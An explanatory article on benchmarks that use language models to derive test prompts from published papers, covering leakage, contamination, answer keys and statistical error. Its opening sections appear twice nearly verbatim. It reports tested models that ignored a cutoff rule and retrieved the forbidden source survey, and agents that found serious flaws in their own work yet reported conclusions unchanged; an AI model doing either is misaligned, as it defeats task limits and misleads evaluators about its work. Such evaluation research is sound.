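# Deriving benchmark prompts from published papers with language models, and the validity of the resulting tasks

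## What is a reverse-engineered prompt, and why make one?

A reverse-engineered prompt is a test question that a language model writes by working backwards from a finished study. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a prompt is the text someone gives them as input. People who want to test how well these systems do research need questions with known answers. A published study already contains an answer, so they have a language model read the study and write a question that it might have set out to answer. Another model then attempts the question without seeing the study.

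In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied this process to "Lost in the Middle", a 2024 paper about how language models use long inputs. The paper's main finding is that models answering a question from a stack of documents are most accurate when the relevant document is at the start or end of the stack, and least accurate when it is in the middle. Wang, Bai and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro break each paper they used into a tree of larger and smaller questions. From the tree for "Lost in the Middle" they took the question "How does model accuracy depend on the position of relevant information in the context?" An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives this question and has to design and run its own experiments, without seeing the original experimental design or conclusion. The agent scores if its report reaches the same finding as the paper.

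In this example, "Lost in the Middle" is the source paper, GPT-5 Pro is the generator model, and the question is the derived prompt. The U-shaped finding is the answer key, which is what graders compare responses against. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives prompts from survey papers and uses each survey's reference list as the answer key. Other benchmarks use a rubric, which is a list of criteria a good response should meet, or the preferences of human experts.

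A set of tasks like these, together with a way of scoring them, is a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the task is a set of school mathematics problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Social scientists call such phenomena constructs. Unlike a person's height, a construct cannot be measured directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

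*FIRE-Bench* combines two measures into one score: the share of an agent's claims that match the paper's findings, and the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovered. The best agents, running on 2025 models, scored below 50 out of 100. The score measures agreement with a few dozen published papers. It also measures research skill only if agents cannot score well by remembering the papers, and if sound work does not lose points for reaching a different conclusion. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and only 53.4% of them offered any evidence of construct validity.

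### Recovering a prompt and inventing one

"Reverse prompt engineering" is also the name of a different task, in which someone tries to recover a real prompt. In Li and Klabjan's *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2025), a person sends a prompt p to a language model n times and gets a set of responses A. The aim is to use A alone to produce a guess p′ that minimises d(p, p′), where d is some measure of the difference between two prompts.

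Their method needs only five responses. A language model reads them and proposes five candidate prompts. The method runs each candidate through the model and scores the new output by its word overlap with the five real responses. The model then describes how the new outputs differ from the real ones and revises the candidates based on those differences, and the best five go on to the next round. After five rounds, the researchers compare the best candidate with the true prompt. On average, it was 5.1% closer to the true prompt than the previous best method's result for outputs from Llama 2, and 9.5% closer for outputs from GPT-3.5.

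"Lost in the Middle" was not written in response to a prompt, so there is no original prompt p, and d(p, p′) cannot be computed for a guess p′. The generator model has to invent a prompt. *ReportBench* uses "reverse prompt engineering" in this sense, for writing a query "whose ideal answer is precisely that paper". In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had a model write questions that "might have motivated" a research proposal, and I think it is important to keep the "might".

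## What is a reverse-engineered prompt, and why make one?

A reverse-engineered prompt is a test question that a language model writes by working backwards from a published study. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a prompt is the text given to the model as input. People who want to test how well these systems do research need questions with known answers. A published study already contains an answer, so they have a language model read the study and write a question that it might have been designed to answer. The model under test then attempts the question without the study.

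"Lost in the Middle", a 2024 paper about how language models use long inputs, has gone through this process. Its main finding is that models answering a question from a stack of documents do best when the relevant document is at the start or end of the stack and worst when it is in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave papers like this one to GPT-5 Pro, which broke each into a tree of larger and smaller questions. For "Lost in the Middle", they chose the question "How does model accuracy depend on the position of relevant information in the context?" An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives the question, datasets and evaluation criteria, but not the original design or conclusion. It has to design and run its own experiments, and it scores if its report finds the same U-shaped pattern.

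Here "Lost in the Middle" is the source paper, GPT-5 Pro is the generator model, and the question is the derived prompt. The U-shaped finding is the answer key, meaning whatever the graders compare responses against. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) derives prompts from survey papers and uses each survey's reference list as the key. Other benchmarks use a rubric (a list of criteria a good response should meet) or the preferences of human experts.

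A set of tasks like these, together with a way of scoring them, is a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, their example, the task is a set of school mathematics problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Social scientists would call that phenomenon a construct. Unlike a person's height, a construct can't be measured directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

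*FIRE-Bench* scores agents by combining the share of an agent's claims that match a paper's findings with the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovers. The best agents, running on 2025 models, scored below 50 out of 100. The score measures agreement with a few dozen published papers. It also measures research skill only if agents cannot score well by remembering the paper and do not lose points for sound work that reaches a different conclusion. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

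### Recovering a prompt and inventing one

"Reverse prompt engineering" is also the name of a different task, which is to recover a prompt that was actually used. In Li and Klabjan's *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2025), a person sends a prompt p to a language model n times and gets a set of responses A. The aim is to produce, from A alone, a guess p′ that minimises d(p, p′), where d is some measure of the difference between two prompts.

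The method needs only five responses. A language model reads them and proposes five candidate prompts. The researchers then run each candidate through the model and score the new output by its word overlap with the five real responses. The model describes how the new outputs differ from the real ones and revises the candidates accordingly, and the best five go on to the next round. After five rounds, the researchers compare the best candidate with the true prompt. On average, its similarity to the true prompt was higher than the previous best method's, by 5.1% on outputs from Llama 2 and 9.5% on outputs from GPT-3.5.

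A source paper such as "Lost in the Middle" was not written from a prompt, so there is no p to compare with the guess p′, and d(p, p′) cannot be computed. The generator model has to invent a prompt. *ReportBench* uses "reverse prompt engineering" in this sense, for producing a query "whose ideal answer is precisely that paper". In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had a model write questions that "might have motivated" a research proposal, which rightly presents the questions as guesses.

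Many prompts fit the same paper. For "Lost in the Middle", one could just as well ask whether language models make good use of long inputs, or whether shuffling the documents changes the answer. The generator model in *ReportBench* writes three prompts for every survey: a single sentence, a paragraph and a detailed brief. Wang and colleagues had a tree to choose from, and took the question one level above the experiment because giving the agent the experiment would have left it nothing to design. Even the tree covers only the route the original authors took, and leaves out other experiments that could have led to the same finding. The benchmark makers therefore partly decide which prompt a paper yields, and their choice changes how hard the task is.

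Li and Klabjan's internal check runs each candidate prompt and keeps the one whose output looks most like the original text. It would be a bad way to choose prompts for papers, because the prompt most likely to regenerate a paper is one that already contains its conclusions. Wording that reveals part of the answer is called prompt leakage. Li and Klabjan met a mild form of it when their model had a single response to work from. Its guess included details such as "customer service" and "cybersecurity", which came from the response and not the prompt. With five responses those details dropped out. A source paper is always a single response, so the generator model is exposed to leakage from the start.

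### From training data to test material

The technique began as a way to make training data. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) took human-written documents from Wikipedia and a large web collection and used language models to write instructions that those documents could answer, which it called "reverse instructions". A few months later, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its better-known name. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where researchers take real sentences in the target language and have a model generate the source sentences.

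Li, Yu and colleagues used 3,200 instructions and responses written by people to train a model to predict the instruction from the response. They then used it to generate instructions for 502,133 passages of web text. A second model, trained to predict responses from instructions, rated every pair on a five-point scale, and the strictest cutoff kept 41,821 of them, about 8%. Training on the filtered pairs made the model better at following instructions, but training on the unfiltered pairs did not, however many they added. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) kept both the reverse generation and the filtering.

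The trouble came partly from the web text, which is of mixed quality, and partly from the predicted instructions. Starting from peer-reviewed papers helps only with the text. A faulty prompt also does more harm in a benchmark than in training, because it hardly matters among 40,000 training examples but accounts for a hundredth of the score in a benchmark of 100 tasks.

Model-written test material of all kinds is now common. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, screened about 1.15 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026, and found 14,767 that introduced or updated a way of evaluating language models. Among these, the share using material that a generative model had helped to produce rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024, then levelled off, at 52.5% in 2025 and 51.3% in the first eight months of 2026. Of the 2026 papers, 79.0% still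 used some human material, often alongside the generated kind.

A language model assigned the labels behind these figures. Wang checked a random 100 papers by hand and found that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how often the labels for material were right. If one label in twenty were wrong, the small change since 2024 could actually be a rise or a fall, but there would still be a large increase from 2022. Human reviewers working with Bean and colleagues found model-generated items in 31.2% of their 445 benchmarks, a lower figure from an earlier and more selective sample.

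Neither study counts prompts derived from papers separately, though they are presumably a small part of the total. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for agents that search the web and write long reports, treats tasks reverse-engineered from expert or other human material as a class and lists five examples, including *ReportBench*.

### Why build tests this way

Having experts write benchmark tasks is slow and expensive. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human labour to produce 101 prompts and 2,593 grading criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt. For *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, a single rubric and its notes took "many tens of hours" and the help of one of the replicated paper's authors. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues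 (2025) had a model extract 6,872 research goals, each with its own rubric, from machine learning papers. At 28 hours each, one person would need nearly a century of full-time work to write them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since three people worked on every prompt in *ResearchRubrics* and nobody reviewed most of the extracted goals.

Papers also supply answers that experts have already worked out. Li, Zeng and colleagues chose surveys for *ReportBench* because specialists write them and peer reviewers check them. Having these answers also lets a model set a task that it could not solve itself, because the generator model is given the paper, including the solution, while the tested model is given only the goal. Goel and colleagues call this difference a creator-solver gap. The drawback is that the answer key holds only the answer that the authors happened to reach. Wang and colleagues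 separately counted agents that reached a different result by a valid route, and found few.

Benchmarks also wear out. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score yet seen on it. They built an index from the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, which on this index means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count depends heavily on how the formula handles test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, it counts 10,000 items as 100. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks hardly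 changed.

New papers appear every day, so a benchmark built from them can be large and its makers can keep replacing the questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend both, but they found no evidence that model-written questions last longer. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age, and the fully synthetic ones were too new to judge.

### Three meanings of "held-out"

New questions help only if the tested model has not been exposed to them before. Researchers usually call such questions "held-out", but they use the term in three different senses.

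Material from recent papers can be absent from a model's training data. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for finding related ideas in the scientific literature, takes its test papers from January to early May 2026, after the public release of every model it evaluates. Goel and colleagues did the same with one of their test sets, using preprints from August and September 2025. Their medical papers go back to 2023, and they accept that there may be some contamination, meaning that the tested model may have been trained on the source paper or the task.

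It can also mean that developers cannot see the questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, publishes 30 items and hides 112, on the grounds that published items end up in the next generation of training data. However, *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that outsiders who cannot inspect the tasks have trouble working out why a score changed, and that developers can still test privately and publish only their good results. Hidden questions may not prevent saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, which is too few to settle the matter.

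Finally, it can mean that no source paper is used for both training and testing. One paper can yield many questions, and a model that has trained on some of them has learned a good deal about the rest. *SciEGQA* (2025) therefore divides its 80 papers by document and keeps different versions of the same work together. *CS-54k* (2025) divides its 54,076 questions individually, so questions from one paper can appear in both training and testing. The paper acknowledges that its scores therefore measure how a model handles new questions about a shared collection of papers, not how it handles papers it has never seen.

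A benchmark can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others. If someone derives a question from "Lost in the Middle" tomorrow and keeps it secret, most current models may well still know about the U-shaped curve the paper reports, because they were trained after it came out.

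## How does a language model turn a paper into a task?

Benchmarks built from papers test quite different skills, from finding references to running experiments, but their makers follow roughly the same steps.

1. Select the source papers. Each has to contain something that a grader can check, and the task has to be feasible for a model with ordinary tools. Most makers use published papers, though *TASTE* starts from research proposals.
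2. Extract the parts. A generator model reads each paper and sorts its contents into pieces, such as the background, the research question, the method and the findings.
3. Decide what to reveal. The makers usually set one rule for every paper, for example that the tested model gets the question but not the method.
4. Write the prompt. The generator model may phrase it freely, or the makers may put the extracted pieces into a template, along with datasets, a budget and instructions.
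5. Build the answer key, usually from what the prompt leaves out.
6. Filter. The makers drop tasks that are trivial or that no model could carry out, and often trim the rest to balance the subjects.

The third step has the most influence on what a benchmark tests, because a model only has to work out what it hasn't been told. Four benchmarks differ widely in what they tell the model. In *ReportBench* (Li and colleagues), the model receives a topic and writes a literature survey on it. In *FIRE-Bench* (Wang and colleagues), it receives a question from a published study and runs experiments to answer it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced *AutoResearchEval*, in which an agent receives an open problem and carries out a whole study, from hypothesis to written paper. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested only planning, by giving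 the model an idea for a study and having it write the plan.

| Benchmark | What the tested model sees | What stays hidden | Generator model | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReportBench*, Li and colleagues | A request for a survey at one of three levels of detail, a cutoff date, and the title of the source survey, which it must not use | The survey's text and references | Unnamed | The survey's reference list |
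| *FIRE-Bench*, Wang and colleagues | A research question, datasets, a metric and a budget | The original experimental design and the conclusion | GPT-5 Pro | The findings reported with one main figure or table |
| *AutoResearchEval*, Fei and colleagues (70 open-ended tasks) | What the field believed before the paper, and the problem that this left open | Method, experiment, claims and conclusion | Unnamed | The claims and conclusion serve as a reference, but the grade depends on failures in the agent's process |
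| *Idea2Plan*, Huang and colleagues | A research idea that includes the core method, and headings for the plan | Results, names, and the details of the paper's plan | o4-mini | A rubric of yes/no questions based on the paper's plan |

### Choosing the papers

*ReportBench* needs papers with long reference lists that experts have vetted. Li and colleagues started from the records of every paper on arXiv and kept those submitted since 2020 that had "survey" or "review" in the title and a note saying that a journal or conference had accepted them. Astronomy produced many false matches, presumably because astronomers also call a map of the sky a survey, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check titles and abstracts and remove papers that were not literature reviews, which left 678. They then sorted these by field with Gemini 2.5 Pro and cut them down to 100 to get a more even spread, though the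 balance they could achieve was limited because arXiv holds mostly science and engineering papers.

To find experiments that an agent could run for *FIRE-Bench*, Wang and colleagues searched the proceedings of three machine learning conferences. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out about 50 empirical studies of how language models behave. Two of the researchers read these and kept 30. Each had to use only public data and models, run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and report a specific finding in a figure or table. The final list also includes three preprints and two journal articles, one of which is "Lost in the Middle", so the conference search cannot have been the only source. Wang and colleagues later added ten papers on computer vision and neural networks, and released extracted questions for 60 more without running agents on them.

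Fei and colleagues collected 5,878 papers from nine scientific fields and had the generator model fill in a form for each. They then used the completed forms to decide which papers could become tasks. They dropped a paper if its experiments took place entirely in a wet lab, if its data were not public, or if a single lookup would answer its question. The resulting 100 tasks cover seven fields. Thirty of them follow the method of NatureBench, another benchmark made from published research, and have a number for the agent to improve. The other 70 are open-ended.

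*Idea2Plan* is the least demanding, because nobody has to run anything and almost any good paper contains a plan. Huang and colleagues started with papers that the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for talks or special notice. Their main constraint was the date, so they excluded any paper that appeared on arXiv before October 2024, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. They then drew 200 papers at random for the test and 30 for development.

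### Writing the prompt

The generator model in *ReportBench* receives the survey's full text and date. Its shortest prompts name only a field, such as ways to represent radar data in autonomous driving. Paragraph-length prompts add subtopics. The one for a survey on how self-driving vehicles locate themselves with laser scans lists three families of methods to cover. The longest prompts are close to an outline. One, on classifying text with graph neural networks, sets out the two main approaches, names individual models such as TextGCN and BertGCN, lists the standard datasets and limits the search to leading conferences and journals. The papers that introduced those models are very likely in the survey's reference list, so this prompt gives away part of the answer key.

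For each of the 100 tasks, Li and colleagues picked one of the three versions at random. The overall score therefore mixes tasks that name only a topic with tasks that come with an outline.

Every prompt also has a cutoff date, which matches the survey's last update. The date limits the tested model to literature that the survey's authors could have read. It was also meant to stop models from finding the survey itself, but some ignored the date and retrieved the survey. Li and colleagues then added a rule that gives the survey's full title and forbids referring to it. The prompt therefore identifies the paper that the model's references will be compared with, and the rule is the only safeguard against the model looking that paper up.

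*FIRE-Bench* uses a more formal extraction step, in which GPT-5 Pro builds a tree of questions. Each branch ends in a leaf that describes a single experiment, including its dataset, method, metric, conclusion, and the figure or table that reports the result. Wang and colleagues instructed the model to take all of this from the paper and to mark missing details as uncertain. To make a task, they choose a leaf that corresponds to a main figure or table and add its dataset and metric to the question one level up.

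The agent therefore receives more than a question. One task comes from a study of whether language models can correct their own reasoning. The agent receives a question about how self-correction affects performance on mathematics, common sense and multi-step questions. It also receives the three datasets to use, the two models to study (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), the setting that controls how random their output is, a limit of 300 calls to each model, and the rule for marking answers. These details make the task less open than its question suggests, but the agent still has real decisions to make about how to prompt for self-correction, how many rounds to allow and what to compare the results with.

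*AutoResearchEval* leaves more to the agent. The generator model fills in a form with seven fields: premise, tension, motivation, method, experiment, key claims and conclusion. The premise is what the field already believed. The tension is the gap, contradiction or anomaly that prompted the new work, and Fei and colleagues instructed the model not to restate the conclusion there. Of the seven fields, only the premise and the tension go into the prompt. In one task, for instance, the agent has to find the data and choose a method to determine whether ground temperature is a valid stand-in for air temperature in studies of cities. The rest of the prompt is the same for every open-ended task and takes the agent through six stages, beginning with a hypothesis and a statement of what result would refute it. The template opens with a title, which would identify the source paper if it were the paper's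 own.

Two features of this extraction could produce weak tasks. Fei and colleagues cut each paper's text to 14,000 characters before the model read it. That is a little over 2,000 words, much less than a typical journal article. If the cut removes the end of the paper, the model has to take the conclusion from the abstract or introduction. The form also suits only papers that resolve a tension, and some don't. One of the 70 open-ended tasks comes from a survey of methods for detecting anomalies in time-series data, and its "tension" is little more than the need for an up-to-date classification of those methods.

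In *Idea2Plan*, o4-mini writes the prompt from the abstract alone. It rewrites the abstract as a first-person proposal, removing the results and the names of any new methods or datasets but keeping the core technical approach. Huang and colleagues gave it an example based on an abstract about models for understanding scientific literature. The rewritten version omits the models' name and the claim that they improved on earlier ones, but keeps the two kinds of training and the data preparation steps. The prompt therefore includes the original researchers' approach, which *FIRE-Bench* and *AutoResearchEval* both leave out. This suits the task, because the tested model has to know what the study is in order to plan it.

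*ReportBench* and *AutoResearchEval* do not name the model that wrote their prompts, so outsiders can't check whether any tested model answered prompts it wrote itself. In *Idea2Plan*, o4-mini extracts the ideas and plans, is one of the tested models, and grades the responses.

### Building the answer key

Li and colleagues built the key for *ReportBench* without a language model. They extracted the citations from each survey's source files and kept the references that the main text cites, an average of 153 per survey. They score each response on precision, the share of its references that appear in the survey's list, and recall, the share of the survey's list that the response includes. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, had a precision of 38.5% and a recall of 3.3% in July 2025.

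Recall is very low mostly because the reports cite few sources. The agent cited about ten per report, so even a perfect set would have covered only about 6% of the survey's reference list. Li and colleagues treat recall as less important than precision because many of a survey's references support the same point. When precision is calculated, a good paper that the survey omits counts as a mistake. Other parts of the benchmark check whether the statements in a report are true and match their cited sources, without using the survey.

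For *FIRE-Bench*, the answer key is the caption of the chosen figure or table and the text that describes it. GPT-5.2 splits both the key and the agent's conclusion into single claims and looks for matches. The score combines precision p and recall r, here counted over claims instead of references, as F1 = 2pr / (p + r). An agent with p = 0.75 and r = 0.5 scores 0.6. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent gains little from making a single safe claim or dozens of guesses.

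This kind of answer key depends on the paper being right and on the agent choosing a similar design. One *FIRE-Bench* task concerns whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. Wang and colleagues report that every agent they tested skipped the first step, and that two of the four scored zero. Yet one agent's conclusion, printed in full in their paper, describes removing the racial cues first and then finding no significant difference between groups. That agent's study was seriously flawed because its code could read only 36% of GPT-3.5's replies, but a flawless study with the same result would also have lost points. The key that Wang and colleagues quote for this task also fits the question poorly, because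 it concerns expensive procedures and perceptions of patients rather than predicted costs and lengths of stay.

*Idea2Plan* is designed to allow for different approaches to the same idea. o4-mini reads the full paper and writes the plan that its authors might have started with, in the future tense and under fixed headings. A model then turns the plan into yes/no questions. Huang and colleagues told this model to include only what any good plan for the idea would need, and to leave out the paper's own terms and unusual choices.

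The example paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. The research idea is to test whether the answers obtained this way are any good. The researchers would train models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, jailbreak those models, and measure how much accuracy drops. One rubric question checks whether the plan trains the model on prompts paired with refusals, and another checks whether it considers misuse of the evaluation. A third is about "the magnitude of the jailbreak tax". That phrase comes from the paper's title and is not in the research idea, so the question breaks the rule about the paper's own terms. A grader could still accept a plan that described the same thing in different words.

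A plan's score is the share of questions it satisfies, averaged over five sections. Given a one-line instruction, GPT-5 wrote plans that satisfied 70.9% of the questions on methods and 47.7% of those on related literature. The prompt contains the core method but no references, which may explain part of the gap, though finding the right papers is probably harder anyway.

The 70 open-ended tasks in *AutoResearchEval* hardly use the source paper as a key. Fei and colleagues keep its claims and conclusion as a reference, but they grade how the agent worked, not whether it agreed with the paper. A judge model reads the agent's code, logs, data and report and looks for 45 kinds of failure, which human experts had identified by studying earlier runs. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. (The 800 runs include the 30 tasks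 with a numerical target, where the agent also gets a score.)

Grading the process avoids penalising an agent for a sound result that differs from the paper's. However, it gives up the main advantage of starting from a published paper, which is that someone has already worked out an answer. An agent that worked carefully but reached a false conclusion could score rather well.

### One paper, four tasks

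"Lost in the Middle" is a real *FIRE-Bench* task. The other three prompts here illustrate what each design might produce from the same paper.

In *FIRE-Bench*, the agent given the question about position must decide how many documents to use, which positions to test and how many questions to ask. One agent used 20 documents and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 200 questions for each position. Accuracy was 53.4% when the relevant document was among the first five, 42.7% when it was in the middle and 45.1% when it was among the last five. The small rise at the end was not statistically significant. The answer key is the full U-shape, so a cautious agent that left out this rise would miss part of the answer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reported only that accuracy fell after the beginning, and they classed this as a failure to notice the slight recovery at the end.

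*ReportBench* would have screened out "Lost in the Middle" because it is not a survey. If the paper had been included, a short prompt might read: "Please review research on how language models use long inputs, citing only work published before this date. Do not refer to 'Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts'." The title nearly states the paper's finding, but this would not harm the score, because responses would be graded against the paper's reference list and not checked for the finding.

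For *AutoResearchEval*, the background might be that language models can now accept very long inputs, and that developers assume they can use everything in them. The open question might be "Nobody has tested whether models use information equally well wherever it appears." The prompt would withhold the documents, the method and the result, but it would still point the agent towards position. A vaguer version, such as "Nobody has tested how well models use long inputs", would hide more, but an agent might study the effect of length and never vary position. The generator model has to make this trade-off for each paper when it writes the tension.

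An *Idea2Plan* prompt might read: "We want to find out how well language models use long inputs. We will give them a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contains the answer, and move that document through the stack to see how accuracy changes." The prompt would leave out the result, the choice of models and the related work. The rubric might include "Does the plan keep the number of documents the same while changing the position?" and "Does the plan compare several models?"

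This last prompt contains the experimental design that *FIRE-Bench* withholds, so it would ruin that task if an agent saw it. Telling a model about the U-shape would reveal the whole *FIRE-Bench* answer key but would help much less in *Idea2Plan*, where the rubric covers the researchers' plan, not their findings. Whether a piece of information counts as leakage depends on the answer key.

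## What happened when a safety research benchmark was built this way?

AI safety researchers often have to choose between projects long before anyone can tell which was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig et al., August 2026) tests whether language models make the same choices as experienced safety researchers. The model reads two research proposals and predicts which one a particular researcher scored higher.

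The derived prompts serve a different purpose here than in *FIRE-Bench* or *ReportBench*, because the tested model never has to answer them. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote proposals in response to the prompts, and human researchers judged those proposals. The answer key therefore consists entirely of human preferences and takes nothing from the source proposals. A bad prompt can still lead to proposals that are not worth comparing, and it can distract the tested model, which sees the prompt in half of the runs.

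### From 93 proposals to 45 questions

The benchmark started with 93 proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote the proposals, which were about 700 words each. Opus 4.6 read each proposal, identified the practical problem behind it and wrote questions that might have prompted the proposal.

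One of these questions comes from an imagined team testing defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. The defences do well in tests, but after release "novel attacks get through that look nothing like the test set". The team suspects its tests measure something other than real robustness, and asks what research would help.

Baig and colleagues discarded a question if it was too vague, missed the proposal's real motivation or leaked its key insight. For example, suppose the proposal behind the prompt-injection question was to test defences only on types of attack that their developers had never seen. "How can we make models more secure?" would be too vague, since almost any security project answers it. "How can we collect more examples of known attacks?" would miss the motivation, because the defences already stop the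 known attacks. "Should we test on types of attack that developers have never seen?" would give away the idea. As with the prompts in *AutoResearchEval*, making a question less vague brings it closer to leaking the insight. The real question comes close to doing so, because the suspicion that the tests measure the wrong thing is already part of a diagnosis.

Baig and colleagues also wrote some questions themselves, bringing the total to 67, and later cut it to 45. They do not report how many questions failed for each reason, whether two people judged them independently, or how many of the final 45 came from the model. The last number would be the most useful to anyone copying the method. Even if the model had written all 67, it would have produced less than one usable question per proposal.

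### From 45 questions to 92 pairs

For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short proposals in 20 batches of four, graded them, and kept the best of each batch. An AI agent, also running on Opus 4.6, chose three of the remaining 20, with people commenting on their variety. Finally, the model expanded and compressed each chosen proposal ten times, and a model judge picked the best version.

| Stage | Number left | Who or what made the selection |
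|---|---|---|
| Human proposals | 93 | Fellows Program researchers wrote them |
| Questions | 67 | Opus 4.6 and the benchmark's makers wrote them |
| Final questions | 45 | The benchmark's makers, with an AI agent |
| Drafts for those questions | 3,600 | Opus 4.6 wrote them |
| Drafts after grading | 900 | Opus 4.6 |
| Final proposals | 135 | An AI agent, with human feedback |
| Pairs with a clear preference | 166 | A rule about confidence and score gaps |
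| Benchmark pairs | 92 | A limit on how often a proposal can appear |

Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, judged the 135 proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored each one from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo reading and four for discussion.

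Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Before discussion, these preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement has also been low outside safety research. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with computer science expertise compared AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 58% of the time.

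After discussion, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence agreed 68% of the time. The rate was 59% for strong-confidence preferences from before the discussion and 49% for revised preferences at all levels of confidence, so neither discussion nor confidence was enough on its own to reach 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than cancel out noise. Some of the benefit probably came from correcting mistakes, since 17% of the disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. However, the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points.

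For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions, since everyone used the same scale. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, 18 with answers to the same question and 74 with answers to different questions.

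Researchers agree with these final labels an estimated 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each from someone outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner before giving their final scores, whereas the models worked alone.

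The labels come from a narrower group than "ten researchers" suggests. One person supplied 38 of the 92, and three people supplied 79.

### How much can 92 pairs show?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

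√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error for Fable 5 is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its 60% score, from 50% to 70%, so the lower end only just reaches the score expected from guessing.

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is no harder to compute. For *TASTE*, the choice of interval makes little difference at 92 pairs and a bit more at 18.

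| Score | Pairs | Standard error | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92 | 5.1 points | 50–70% | 50–69% |
| 50% | 92 | 5.2 points | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| 50% | 18 | 11.8 points | 27–73% | 29–71% |
| 33% | 18 | 11.1 points | 12–55% | 16–56% |

The best of 19 scores may also be high by chance. If 19 models guessed independently on every pair, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one scored 60% or more. The scores as a whole look much like guessing too, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with the 5.2 points expected from random guessing. Ranking the models is harder still, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a problem of multiple comparisons. Nineteen models make 171 pairings, and at the usual 5% threshold, eight or nine would appear to differ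 even if all the models were equally good.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. But both results come from the same 92 pairs, and the ranking depends on how the instructions are worded. In the main test, which asked the model to predict a given researcher's score, Anthropic's Opus 5 got 51%. When asked for its own opinion instead, Opus 5 got 62%, ahead of Fable 5's 60%.

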